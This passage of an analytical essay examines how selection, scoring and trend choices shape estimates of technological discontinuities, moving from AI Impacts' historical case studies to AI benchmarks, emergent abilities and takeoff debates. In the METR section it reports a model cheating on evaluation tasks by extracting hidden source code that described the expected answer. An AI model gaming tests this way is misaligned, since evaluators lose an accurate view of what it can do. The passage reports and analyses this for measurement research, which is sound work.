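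A forecaster could also relate cost to cumulative production instead of time, an approach known as Wright's law. A surge in production might then explain a sudden fall in cost. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than those based on time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a jump far from one method's forecast would probably be far from the other's too.

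### Limits of the method

Farmer and Lafond's test covers unit costs and a few prices, not heights, speeds or explosive power. They collected whatever data were available, and many of the series are for chemicals and end by the early 1970s. They also did not adjust for quality, so a television that improved greatly but stayed at the same price would show no progress in their data.

Their selection of technologies makes the forecasts look more accurate than a real forecaster's would have been. After looking at each complete series, they dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which technologies would fail to improve. The remaining series do contain some breaks in trend. The model does not represent these breaks, but the measured errors include their effects.

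The method would be harder to apply to AI Impacts' data, because it needs regular yearly values and most record series have long gaps. It also needs more data points. AI Impacts can calculate a rate from two earlier points, but these give only one past change, which can't show how much the changes vary. With three points, a 95 percent interval has to extend nearly 13 times the estimated standard error on each side of the forecast. The multiple falls to about 2.8 with six points and is close to 2 with thirty.

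## How cases are selected and what the frequencies mean

A researcher can't calculate the probability of a jump without knowing how many metrics could have jumped but did not, even if they measured every jump correctly. The number of such metrics depends on how the cases were selected.

### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

AI Impacts had about ninety suggestions, and around fifty of them were still unexamined or unfinished when it described its methods. The other forty or so don't match the 21 published case studies one to one, because separate suggestions, such as "building heights" and "the Burj Khalifa", could lead to the same case. A single case could also supply several of the 38 trends.

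The public offer of payment favored jumps by design. AI Impacts (2015) wanted examples with more than 20 times the normal annual progress, ideally in less than a year, and guessed that it would pay about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons. Someone who knew of a smooth trend had no reason to submit it. Entrants also had to supply sources, probably including a series of past values, which favored jumps that someone had already documented. Searching Google Images for abrupt graphs is even more selective, because the searcher sees the jump before choosing the metric.

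The effect of easy access to data is less clear. The researchers often abandoned metrics they had started on, and they dropped many suggestions because nobody found relevant data. People keep long lists of the tallest towers and fastest vehicles because such records are exciting, and features like these had the most jumps. But a well-documented trend has fewer gaps that could be mistaken for jumps.

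AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy it is to find large discontinuities and where they tend to arise, not how common they are in a well-defined class of metrics. It therefore had no formal procedure for selecting cases.

### The main counts

AI Impacts gives these totals:

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
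| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 2 |

Although the trends were selected for jumps, 18 of the 38 had no discontinuity of ten years or more. Most trends with a discontinuity had several, but few had more than one that was both large and robust. A noisy or poorly documented series can easily show many discontinuities, few of which would count as robust.

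### One voyage, three discontinuities

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can set records in several related metrics, as in AI Impacts' three trends for speed across the Atlantic. The table gives the size of each discontinuity in years.

| Event | Passengers | Military payloads | Short messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus's second voyage, 1493 | 1,465 | 1,465 | 1,465 |
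| First telegraph cable, 1858 | – | – | 2,085 |
| Second telegraph cable, 1866 | – | – | 1,335 |
| Steamship Oregon, 1884 | 10 | 10 | – |
| First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 | 351 | – |
| Focke-Wulf Condor, 1938 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Lockheed Constellation, 1945 | 25 | 25 | – |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | – | ~500 | – |
| Concorde, 1973 | 19 | – | – |
| SR-71, 1974 | 21 | – | – |

These ten events account for 16 discontinuities. Before 1858, passengers, weapons and letters all crossed on the same ships, so AI Impacts uses its passenger data for messages in that period. It also uses that data for military payloads until 1957. Columbus's second voyage therefore adds three large discontinuities to the total, although it probably owed little to better technology.

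The 14 large robust discontinuities contain fewer repeats. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in three height trends, the Great Eastern in two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight in two speed trends. The other seven events appear once each.

Repeated counting has less effect on the share of trends with a jump, because smooth trends also come in groups, including three each from particle accelerators and telecommunications. Nine of the 21 case studies (43 percent) contain a large robust discontinuity, compared with 32 percent of trends. Merging the three Atlantic cases into one lowers the share of case studies to 7 of 19 (37 percent).

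The bigger problem is that the 38 trends are related, so they contain less information than 38 independent ones would. Even if the 19 merged cases were a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the true share would run from about 20 to 60 percent.

### Four base rates

AI Impacts reports the frequency of large robust discontinuities in four main ways, which answer different forecasting questions.

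| Measure | Frequency | Question for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trends | 32% | Will this metric jump at some point in a period like those studied? |
| Rate per trend per year | about 0.1% | Will it jump next year? |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | If a new entry appears, will it be a jump? |
| Share of total progress | 14% | Will the metric pass a given level during a jump? |

The 32 percent figure combines periods of very different lengths. Some height series go back thousands of years, while the data on image recognition run from 2010 to 2012. If a metric had a constant 0.1 percent chance of a jump each year, it would take nearly 390 years to reach a 32 percent chance, and its chance over the next 20 years would be only about 2 percent. Keeping only records doesn't change the number of trends in the figure's denominator, but it makes metrics without a surviving list of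 records hard to include.

The yearly rate is the average of the trends' individual rates. Suppose one trend jumped once in 100 years and another once in 10,000. Their rates are 1 percent and 0.01 percent, so the average is about 0.5 percent. Pooling the trends, by dividing the two jumps by all 10,100 years, gives about 0.02 percent. AI Impacts' pooled rate for its own data is also about 0.02 percent, but it warns that this figure depends heavily on thousands of early years with poor data. The average suits a forecaster who picks a trend at random and then a year from its history, but neither figure accounts for the faster pace of modern technology.

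Both yearly rates include years without a record, whether engineers tried and failed or nobody tried. A low rate can therefore result from a lack of attempts.

The share of data points that are discontinuities depends most on the decision to keep only records. It gives the chance that a new record, rather than any new product, is a discontinuity. If one product in 20 sets a record, only about one product in 1,400 would be a large robust discontinuity. A more thorough search for records also lowers the share. Adding 50 minor records to a series of 50 would halve it without changing the number of discontinuities. AI Impacts does not apply the rule of keeping only records uniformly, since its altitude chart includes many objects that did not set records, which the researchers collected inconsistently.

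The share of progress is ten times the share of data points because a jump covers much more of the scale than an ordinary step. For a level chosen at random between a metric's first and last values, the chance that the metric passed it during a large robust discontinuity is 14 percent on average. Among trends with at least one such discontinuity, the average is 38 percent.

Records-only data suit this measure best, since attempts that fell short of the record don't change the total gain. But the result depends on the scale and on where the series ends. Fat Man accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the rise in explosive power per unit of weight since gunpowder, or about 86 percent on a logarithmic scale. The series stops at early nuclear weapons, so improvements in later bombs don't reduce that share. Across all trends, the scale matters less, and large robust jumps account for 16 percent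 of logarithmic progress.

### Are the frequencies an upper bound?

AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. Selection for jumps makes this plausible, but the researchers also missed some. Suppose a share p of similar metrics had a large robust jump at some time. If selection makes such metrics s times as common in the sample, and the researchers detect a fraction c of them, the share they report is roughly

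p × s × c

The share of selected metrics in which researchers find jumps exceeds the true share of all metrics with jumps only if s × c is greater than 1, where s is the factor by which selection raises the frequency of metrics with jumps and c is the fraction of those metrics that the researchers detect. If they miss half of the metrics with jumps, selection must at least double the frequency of such metrics for the observed share to be an upper bound on the true share.

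The researchers could have missed jumps for several reasons. They compared the image-recognition program AlexNet with only two years of earlier results. They did not test Atlantic crossing speeds between 1493 and 1841, and they ended the message series in the 1920s. A measure of how long a material can delay a pulse of light may have had a large discontinuity in 1994, but the data were too poor to tell. They also avoided metrics very similar to ones they already knew had jumped.

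A fair yearly rate should also count only the years that were tested. AI Impacts found one large robust jump in passenger speed, the 1919 flight. Dividing that one jump by all 482 years from 1492 to 1974 gives a rate of 0.2 percent a year, but dividing it by the roughly 134 years AI Impacts tested gives about 0.75 percent.

Ending a series at a jump raises the measured frequency of jumps. The payload series stops with the R-7 in 1957 because later missiles do not seem to have been much faster. It has two large robust jumps in about 117 tested years, or 1.7 percent a year. Extending it to 2019 without another jump would lower the rate to about 1.1 percent.

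The upper bound is most believable for well-documented metrics over periods like those AI Impacts studied, since the researchers favored jumps at nearly every stage. It's less convincing for a metric's entire history, and it doesn't apply to the chance that a technology will jump on at least one of its metrics. For a technology with five independent metrics, each with a 10 percent chance of a jump, that chance would be 41 percent.

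The overall frequencies also don't directly measure how often jumps occur under intense competition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* nevertheless uses them as an outside view (an estimate from similar past cases) for highly optimized domains. Several of the largest jumps were in metrics, such as altitude, that few people were trying to maximize. The six product performance proxies are closer to highly optimized domains. None had a large discontinuity, but six is a very small sample. Even if 20 percent of such trends had one, a random sample of six would include none about a quarter of the time.

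*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* cites long-run exponential trends for every technological domain. Such trends can't show how common jumps are, because a curve can fit decades of data well even when some individual values are far above it.

### Why AI Impacts revised its view

In an earlier discussion, AI Impacts said that discontinuities of more than about ten years were rare in natural and desirable metrics, and it had verified around five examples. After the larger investigation, Grace concluded that discontinuities, especially large ones, were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

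Her first reason was that she had decided the earlier searches were ineffective. Many suggested jumps had turned out to be smooth progress, and there were few promising suggestions, which she had taken as evidence that few jumps existed. Later the team received better suggestions and found jumps where it wasn't specifically looking.

The second reason was that more systematic calculations detected jumps that people had not noticed by eye. These are weaker evidence of surprising progress, because many were not robust and Grace was unsure how much they mattered. The first reason is more persuasive, but it shows only that the old count was too low and doesn't supply the denominator needed to calculate a frequency.

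### Sempere's ships and voyages

Nuño Sempere investigated two trends independently. He warned in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that his 41-year estimate for the Great Eastern provides little evidence about base rates, since the ship came to his attention because it was surprising.

His other trend was the time needed to travel around the world, for which he calculated discontinuities in the same way as AI Impacts.

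| Change | Year | Discontinuity in travel time (years) | Discontinuity in its logarithm (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later explorers | 1586 | 203 | 240 |
| Liners and trains | 1870 | 740 | 1,986 |
| Aircraft | 1931 | 11 | 40.5 |
| Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1961 | 1 | 27.5 |

Sempere trusts the data mainly between 1870 and 1961, and he is most confident about the jump in 1931. The linear trend would eventually predict negative travel times, which favors the logarithmic estimates. He also reports no discontinuities in yacht races or in liner crossings from 1833 to 1952. Such negative results help, but a few metrics that one person chose still can't show how often discontinuities occur in general.

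### A broader prior

Sempere used a less selective approach in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps, and read briefly about each. In his judgment, 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24 percent of the list. He then assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large robust discontinuity, which gives 4 of 50, or 8 percent.

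A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out in a comment that AI Impacts and Sempere measured different stages of selection. AI Impacts' 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that had a large robust jump, while Sempere's 24 percent is closer to the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates.

The projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere considered seven of them plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Multiplying 24 percent by three sevenths gives about 10 percent. This supports Sempere's rough estimate, but seven cases are very few, and AI Impacts had not chosen them at random.

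The items on Sempere's list also vary in breadth, from condoms to robotics, and a broad field has more chances to include a discontinuity. He found big discontinuities in 24 percent of both broad and narrow categories, but medium ones in 29 percent of broad categories and 10 percent of narrow ones. He acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many of them and suggested pooling several people's assessments.

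His yearly rates are harder to interpret. Among technologies with a big discontinuity, the discontinuity came an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned, which he converted to a rate of about 0.1 percent a year. He then excluded printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This reduced the average wait to 88 years and raised the rate to about 1 percent a year.

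Both averages leave out technologies that never had a big jump. If the other 38 had each gone 200 years without one, there would be 11 jumps in about 8,600 years, or 0.13 percent a year. If only a third of those jumps were large and robust, the rate would be about 0.04 percent. Sempere instead multiplies the 1 percent yearly rate by a 10 percent chance that a technology ever has such a jump, which gives 0.1 percent. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the calculations differ too much for the match to be strong confirmation.

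### A sample that could give a base rate

A researcher who wants a usable frequency should draw technologies at random from a list made for another purpose, such as a product catalog or a patent classification. Someone who doesn't know their histories could then choose the main metric for each, preferably one close to what the technology is for.

M'Hamdi and Jeong come close to this in their study of electronic components. They started with 907 pairs of a product category and a numerical attribute, of which 661 had enough data. They then required a change of at least 41 percent, which left 556. Reviewing what the attributes meant reduced these to 206, and measurement problems removed two more. They report these numbers, so readers can see how much each step excludes. But the minimum change is a mistake for a base rate, because it removes 105 pairs that had enough data but changed by less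 than that, which makes large advances look more common among the rest.

The researcher should also fix the start and end dates before looking at the values, so that no series ends at a jump. Related metrics should together count as one case, and yearly rates should count only years in which tests took place. Where possible, she should record failed attempts too, so that she can calculate the chance of a jump per attempt as well as per record.

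Metrics without usable data still belong in the count. Suppose a researcher draws 200 metrics, finds enough data for 120, and identifies large robust jumps in 12, or 10 percent of the usable metrics. The true share for all 200 could be as low as 6 percent, if none of the other 80 jumped, or as high as 46 percent, if all of them did. Searching archives for data on a random 20 of those 80 would narrow this range far more than adding another 20 famous cases.

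Two hundred metrics with a century of good data each would provide 20,000 trend-years. At a rate of 0.1 percent a year, the researcher should expect about 20 large robust jumps, give or take four or five by chance. That many jumps would be enough to tell a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.02 percent, but not to compare many types of technology.

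## The same choices in measuring AI progress

Two of AI Impacts' 21 case studies are about AI itself, one on a sudden success in image recognition and the other on chess programs.

### Image recognition and chess

In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, researchers built programs to label photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2 percent, and course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) put the 2011 winner's at about 26 percent. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, mislabeled 16.4 percent of the images.

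AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet with the two earlier years on three versions of the same data. AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend in the error rate, 4 years ahead in its logarithm and 6 years ahead in its inverse. The researchers expected the logarithm and the inverse to be closer to straight lines, since cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent.

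None of these results reaches the ten-year threshold, but it was much harder to reach on some scales than on others. To be ten years early, AlexNet had to make eleven years of progress in one. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, it would have needed an error rate of about 14 percent on the inverse scale, about 10 percent on the logarithmic scale, and 2 percent or less on the raw scale. A skilled human annotator had an error rate of 5.1 percent, so even a very good model could hardly have shown a ten-year discontinuity on the raw scale.

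The series also can't show whether a drop like AlexNet's was unusual, because the two earlier results give only one yearly change to compare it with. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". LeNet, an earlier network of the same general kind, appears to date from 1998, before the contest began, so someone who followed only ImageNet winners would have missed more than a decade of work on AlexNet's approach. But a researcher can't simply extend the series with error rates from other contests, because those contests used different images.

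Chess has a much better record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's year-end Elo ratings from 1984 to 2018. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. A player who is d points ahead should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. Each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a linear trend in Elo is an exponential trend in the odds of winning. If the best rating rose by 50 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity within one year would take a gain of 550 points, and the new program would score about 96 percent against the old champion. The ratings could easily have shown a program that strong, but they contain no discontinuity of ten years or more.

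The largest departure from the trend was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. The association moved some programs to faster computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. This gain roughly matches the difference between the jump in the Swedish list and the jumps in two other lists, which had not changed their hardware. Better software and better hardware therefore both contributed, and separating their effects required the other lists.

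The ratings don't cover Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because the association compares programs on standard hardware. They also don't show when computers became better than people, since the programs play one another. The numbers deserve some caution too, because AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia without checking them. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) extends the series to 2023, but part of its data up to 2019 was extracted by hand from a video.

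### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose an AI system must get 20 steps right to finish a task, and its errors are independent. If its chance of getting each step right is p, its chance of finishing is p^20. The table shows what happens if p rises by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Tasks finished | Discontinuity in tasks finished, linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
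| 0 | 80% | 16 | 1.2% | – |
| 5 | 85% | 17 | 3.9% | – |
| 10 | 90% | 18 | 12% | 10 years |
| 15 | 95% | 19 | 36% | 17 years |

The share of finished tasks has two moderate discontinuities, although nothing sudden happened to the system. Both disappear if we assume an exponential trend. A small test makes early progress even harder to see. With 50 attempts in year 0, the system has a 56 percent chance of finishing none, so a researcher might conclude it can't do the task at all.

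A pass mark has a similar effect. In the example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size, but the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result stays at 0 and then goes straight to 1.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these abilities looked emergent because of how they were scored. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. If a correct answer has L tokens and the chance of getting each one right is p, exact-match scoring gives roughly p^L, as in the 20-step example. Counting the wrong tokens instead gives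 roughly L(1 − p), which changes much more gradually.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric made progress look sudden in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The sudden improvement disappeared when each answer was scored by its number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact matches. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The paper also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing suitable metrics.

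This is good evidence that many published jumps came from the scoring, but the smoother metric isn't always better. A customer who needs a correct sum gets little from four correct digits out of five, so the share of fully correct answers may be closer to the model's purpose. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer metric shows smooth progress.

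Later work found jumps that better metrics do not remove. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length.

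*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. The researchers trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that largely failed. The chance of a model succeeding rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. The two groups still appeared when the researchers used a continuous error score.

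They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Training a large model from scratch many times would cost too much, so they reset only its last layers and trained it further, repeating this 80 times.

The number of training runs therefore affects the record, just as the number of attempts affects any running maximum. If a tenth of the models of a given size learn a skill, a laboratory that trains only one will probably conclude that this size is too small. A laboratory that trains ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

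*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports jumps that happen during training. It examines saved versions of small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. On several simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved version and the next. Larger models tended to learn the tasks earlier, but the exact time was random.

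The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. Copying these patterns from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence of an abrupt change inside the model, at least for small models and simple tasks. But buyers usually see only the finished model, so comparing released models would not show when during training the change occurred.

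Most of these studies plot ability against model size, training time or loss, whereas AI Impacts measures discontinuities in calendar years. A sharp rise with size could be spread over years of releases or fall between two models released months apart. AI Impacts also does not count a first step from zero, such as the first success after smaller models score exactly zero. A researcher therefore needs enough test questions to measure very low scores before she can calculate how sudden an emergent ability was.

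It is also unclear how much warning researchers could get. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a warning signal in small models about 84 percent of the way to the point when the capability appears. But using this signal requires knowing what usually comes before a capability, and nobody knows that for most capabilities of concern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden leaps in capability are. In one of its examples, models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. A series of measurements with a fixed prompt would not have shown this jump, because it came from a change in how people used the models.

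### Counting cheating as success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks that people have also done. It then estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column converts each result into months of progress beyond the lowest estimate, assuming that horizons double every four months.

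| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | – |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 months |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | over 18 months |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that by that rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol would therefore set no record under METR's usual rule, but it would under the scoring that gives it more than 270 hours.

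Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule for measuring what work the model will do as asked. It may understate capability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success clearly overstates the model's ability to solve the tasks. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

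Time horizons are imprecise even without this dispute. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. At one doubling every four months, that range spans about nine months of progress. METR judged the model to be on trend, but a measurement this uncertain could hide a jump equal to several months of progress.

METR has since changed the test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that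 recent models can do tasks about a working week long, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

New tasks can change a measured trend, just as new rules changed the land speed record. To separate the effect of the tasks from progress in the models, a researcher should compare models tested on both the old and new sets. Making tasks longer also doesn't ensure that they test judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A single time horizon for tasks with checkable answers would not show this weakness.

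### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two main scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and each harness's main score is the best of its six. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and were all at least 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run.

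TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the Standard harness, and the other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing harnesses. Joining the two scores in one series creates an artificial jump, much as switching from products to laboratory results does.

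The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and Astra made a large gain even with it. The Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do, since capability includes what a model can achieve with suitable software. A record series could use either harness, but one based on provider software would require testing earlier models with their own software too.

ARC Prize describes Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The like-for-like gain gives some support to this. But to measure the gain in years, a researcher would need an earlier trend and a defensible way to extend that trend toward the 100 percent ceiling.

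### Public and internal models

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's list of record-setting models is a running maximum. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the best single break in the index's trend falls in April 2024, when progress sped up from about 8 to about 16 points a year.

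This doubling changed the rate of progress without causing a jump in the level. If records came every three months, the first one after the change would be only three months ahead of the old trend. Even a forecaster who kept using the old rate would be only one year behind after one year, and would take ten years to fall ten years behind.

METR found a similar acceleration inside the AI company Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on a benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that the use of AI in research probably caused most of the speedup, but warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR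 considered most useful.

The result also depends on which models count. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out this explanation and points to faster progress. Researchers should count public models to measure what customers can use, and include internal models to measure what AI companies can do. The two series may show different kinds of change over the same months.

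### Ten years of progress in AI

A ten-year discontinuity in these measures would be enormous. If Epoch's index had been rising by 15 points a year, it would have to gain about 150 points at once. A time horizon that doubles every four months would need 30 extra doublings, a roughly billionfold increase. That would take it from one-hour tasks to tasks that take more than 120,000 years of continuous human work. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the required increase is about ten billionfold, so a small difference in the assumed trend changes the requirement tenfold.

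Some benchmarks can't show a discontinuity of this size. If a score that runs from 0 to 100 percent has been rising linearly by more than 10 points a year, it can't jump by ten years of progress, because that would be more than 100 points. METR's tasks have a similar limit, since they can't measure a horizon far beyond the longest task.

When trends are this fast, the ten-year threshold is a poor guide to whether a jump matters. If horizons double every four months, a model one year ahead of trend can do tasks eight times as long as expected. It might handle eight days of work instead of one, which could disrupt a company's plans or a government's safety rules, but a one-year discontinuity is only a tenth of the minimum size that AI Impacts records.

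METR's estimates for Sol differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how its cheating is treated, but none would come close to a ten-year discontinuity either. Finding no ten-year discontinuity is nearly guaranteed for AI time horizons, so it provides little evidence about whether progress was smooth. For fast trends, a researcher should report the lead over the trend in months, the size of the gain as a multiple, and how both compare with the measurement error.

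### Growth, benchmarks and real work

People who agree on all these numbers may still disagree about which metric matters. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow AI takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This measure counts AI's effects across the whole economy and doesn't depend on a particular test.

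Daniel Kokotajlo, a main author on the AI Impacts investigation, argued in 2020 against using gross domestic product (GDP) in this way. He wanted to know when it would become too late to prevent a disaster, and thought that point could come before AI visibly raised growth. Companies need time to adopt a new technology, and AI could shift power without first raising output. GDP depends on how widely a technology is used as well as how good it is, much as syphilis deaths did for penicillin.

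GDP also has a much slower trend than AI benchmarks. If world output normally grows by 3 percent a year, a doubling within one year would be a discontinuity of about 22 years. The AI systems that caused it could still be exactly on trend in Epoch's index. Whether AI progress was "discontinuous" would then depend on whether the term referred to the technology or its effects.

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, debated this in 2021. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress in what people were trying hard to improve, since many developers would make the small gains before anyone could make a large one. Yudkowsky replied that people can often find a smooth curve afterward, and that they can't predict from a steady fall in a language model's prediction error when a particular ability will appear. The chess ratings favor Christiano's view for one closely watched measure,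 while the studies of small models support Yudkowsky's point about prediction error. Neither settles which metric will matter most for the consequences of advanced AI.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, address the narrower question of how far AI has automated AI research, and doubt that benchmarks are enough to answer it. Most existing ones test software engineering, not the choice of research ideas, and a high score may not translate into faster work in a real company. They suggest that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how spending on capital compares with spending on labor, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. They expect no single metric to be sufficient. For instance, capital's share of spending could rise because AI replaced researchers or because computer chips became more expensive.

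In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already large. He cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the length of research task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A clear advantage of this evidence is that people actually wanted these tasks done. But employees may give AI harder and messier tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even if its capability were rising quickly. A company could check for this by saving a random sample of each month's tasks and giving them to every later model.
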